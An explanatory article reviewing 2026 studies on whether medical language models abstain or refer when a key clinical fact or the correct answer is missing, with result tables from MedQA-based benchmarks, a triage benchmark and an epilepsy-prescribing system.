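A language model often has to answer from an incomplete description of the patient. If its developers tested it on complete descriptions, this is a distribution shift, but a different kind from a change of hospital.

Suppose a blood test is positive in 40% of patients with a certain kind of chest pain. A heart attack is the cause in 95% of those who test positive and 5% of those who test negative. With the test result, the best answer is right 95% of the time. Without it, the probability of a heart attack is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41, so the best answer is "no heart attack", which is right only 59% of the time.

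A model with accurate probabilities would therefore lower its confidence from 0.95 to 0.59, and software with a threshold of 0.85 would refer the patient. But if the model answers as though the test were negative, its confidence stays at 0.95 and the software does not refer the patient. An alarm for unfamiliar patients might not go off either, because the rest of the description looks normal.

When a new scanner causes the errors, a local radiologist may still read the images as well as before, and retraining the model on local images can help. The clinician can't do better than 59% either while a test result is missing, but referral helps because the clinician can obtain that result.

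### Questions with a key fact removed

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and from the study company AMBOSS. They had GPT-4.1 mini find the fact in each question that was most needed to answer it correctly, then rewrite the question without that fact. They then asked language models both versions of each question, with and without an added option to abstain.

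The models included GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version), GPT-4o (August 2024), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano (both April 2025), and open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families. The table gives results on MedQA for models that answered without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The accuracies are from the versions without an option to abstain.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fact removed | Abstained, original | Abstained, fact removed |
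|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.2% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 54.5% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61.1% | 47.7% | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 48.9% |

Removing the fact lowered each model's accuracy by 11 to 15 points, but the three most accurate models hardly abstained more often. Qwen2.5 7B abstained a great deal, but this helped little. Among the questions it answered, its accuracy was about 62% on the originals and 49% on the altered ones, a gap of 13 points, compared with 11 points without the option to abstain. For Qwen2.5 14B, the gap went from 13 points without the option to 12 with it.

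The study recorded no abstentions for any of the four GPT models in any setting, but the GPT-4.1 results need some caution. Adding an option to abstain lowered GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on the original MedQA questions from 54% to 41%, which is hard to explain if it never chose that option. The instructions also stated that exactly one option was correct and asked for a best effort, which may have discouraged abstention.

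Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, and found that adding an option to abstain generally enlarged the sets more than removing a fact did. This is partly because an extra option makes larger sets possible. For GPT-4.1 in the setting above, however, the average set grew from 1.94 to 2.05 options when the option to abstain was added, and to 2.65 when a fact was removed instead. So its token probabilities narrowed down the answer less well when information was missing, although it never abstained. A threshold on those probabilities might have caught some of the altered questions, but the researchers did not use them to withhold answers.

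As a check, human annotators judged whether a clinician would abstain on each of 49 altered questions and compared their judgments with the choices of Qwen models.

| | Clinician would abstain | Clinician would answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model abstained | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Model answered | 33 | 9 | 42 |
| All questions | 38 | 11 | 49 |

Five of the model's seven abstentions were appropriate, a precision of 71.4%. But 38 questions called for abstention, so its recall was only 13.2%. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should. However, 77.6% of all the questions called for abstention, so abstaining on seven at random would have been about as precise. The precision is therefore no evidence that the model picked the right questions, though seven abstentions are too few to show that its choices were useless.

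### Questions with no right answer

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions. Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, adds the option "I abstain" and presents the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. State-of-the-art models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answer options.

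Handler, Bedi and Shah ran a similar test on five named models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (May 2026). They removed the right answer from 250 MedQA questions and 245 from AfriMed-QA, a collection from African countries, and told the models they could abstain. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option anyway. The safety prompt encouraged the models to abstain when uncertain.

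| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

High accuracy on ordinary questions did not prevent this failure to abstain. Vals AI (2026) listed GPT-5.4 at 96.1% on MedQA in April 2026, close to the top score of 96.5%. The safety prompt lowered accuracy on intact questions by only about 1 point for four of the models, so the instructions accounted for much of that failure. Grok 3 improved most but lost more accuracy on intact questions.

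The rates were almost the same on both collections, so the source of the questions mattered far less than the wording of the prompt.

A question with no correct option poses a slightly different problem from one with a missing fact. A doctor who is certain of the diagnosis can see that none of the options is right, and so can abstain without doubting the diagnosis. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that a single confidence threshold fails to distinguish wrong answers from answers to questions that have no right answer, and sets a separate threshold for each. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the two thresholds kept 75% of the correct answers within set limits on both kinds of error, compared with 31% for one threshold. But the limit on wrong answers was 50%, which is far too loose for medicine.

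Handler and colleagues also tested the models on open-ended conversations from HealthBench, a collection with scoring criteria written by physicians. When the models needed more context but nothing in the conversation suggested danger, they gave premature advice in 73–96% of cases. When there were also signs of an emergency, the rate was 5–36%. The models responded to signs of danger much more than to missing information. Other language models scored the responses and may have missed some clinical subtleties.

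Training may help language models handle cases with missing information. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfiDx, a language model trained to recognise cases with too little clinical data for a definite diagnosis.

### Models released in the second half of 2026

No study with altered questions appears to have covered the newest models. The closest results come from Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a company benchmark released in October. It gives each model a summary of a synthetic patient's visit to a general practitioner, and the model decides whether the patient needs more than routine care. There were 640 serious cases and 260 benign ones.

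| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

GPT-6 Astra missed about as few serious cases as the older GPT-5.2 and made a third fewer needless escalations. At the same rates, in a practice where 5% of patients had a serious condition, still only about one in six of its escalations would be for a serious case.

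This kind of referral is based on danger rather than doubt. The summaries state that any symptom not listed is absent, which removes a common kind of missing information. The developers also set aside cases whose right answer could not be known from the summary, which are the cases where a model should abstain. In an audit, 27.0% of answers to the set-aside cases were unsafe according to the reference judgments, compared with 14.8% for the cases that were kept. AI systems, including some of the models being ranked, wrote those judgments.

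### The same thresholds in two groups of epilepsy patients

Few studies have applied the same confidence threshold to a language model's answers on two medical datasets. Outside medicine, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports separate tests on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Its conclusion distinguishes between selecting answers better and abstaining reliably across datasets.

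The closest medical example is *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Its system, MANANA, reads clinic notes on Ugandan children with epilepsy and predicts which combination of drugs the doctor prescribed. It is meant to help frontline clinicians and refer doubtful cases to specialists.

The software leaves the underlying model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, unchanged and revises only its instructions. It compares the model's suggestions with the real prescriptions from 150 visits by 50 patients, and updates the instructions over 15 rounds to account for recurring errors.

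The confidence score measures agreement among five versions of the instructions saved along the way. Each version lists three drug combinations; the first gets 0.85 points, the second 0.11 and the third 0.04. The software averages the points, giving more weight to versions that did better on 20 other patients. With equal weights, a combination listed first by four versions and second by one would score 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.70. By this formula, a combination that all five versions list first scores 0.85, and a higher score is possible only if a version lists the same combination more than once.

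All training and validation patients came from cohort A. Cohort B had different clinicians, record formats and prescribing habits.

| Confidence threshold | Agreement with doctor, A | Coverage, A | Agreement with doctor, B | Coverage, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 86% | 56% | 92% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 33% | 96% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 14% | 99% | 18% |

The score carried over well. At a threshold of 0.90, it multiplied the odds of agreement by about 6.7 in cohort A and 8 in cohort B. The abstract's headline figures, 95% agreement for the most confident half of cases and 99% for the most confident quarter, are for cohort B. The corresponding figures for cohort A were 90% and 96%.

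As with the Messidor photographs and the German mammograms, the new patients were no harder for the model than the old ones, but a conventional model did much worse on them. For children on a single drug at their first visit, a decision-tree model's three suggestions included the right drug 70% of the time in cohort A and 42% in cohort B. For MANANA, the figures were 90% and 87%.

Rajesh and colleagues used test data to choose the thresholds, to illustrate the trade-off, and they say a clinic would have to set its own threshold in advance. A prescription that agrees with the doctor's may not be the best one, since local prescribing depends on which drugs are available and affordable.

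Combinations of drugs were much harder to predict. At first visits, the right combination was among MANANA's three suggestions only 31% of the time in cohort A and 40% in cohort B, so children on several drugs probably make up many of the referrals. The study did not measure how specialists would treat the referred children or respond to being told that the software had deferred. Both cohorts came from referral centres staffed by specialists, so the thresholds have not been tested in the frontline clinics the system is meant for.
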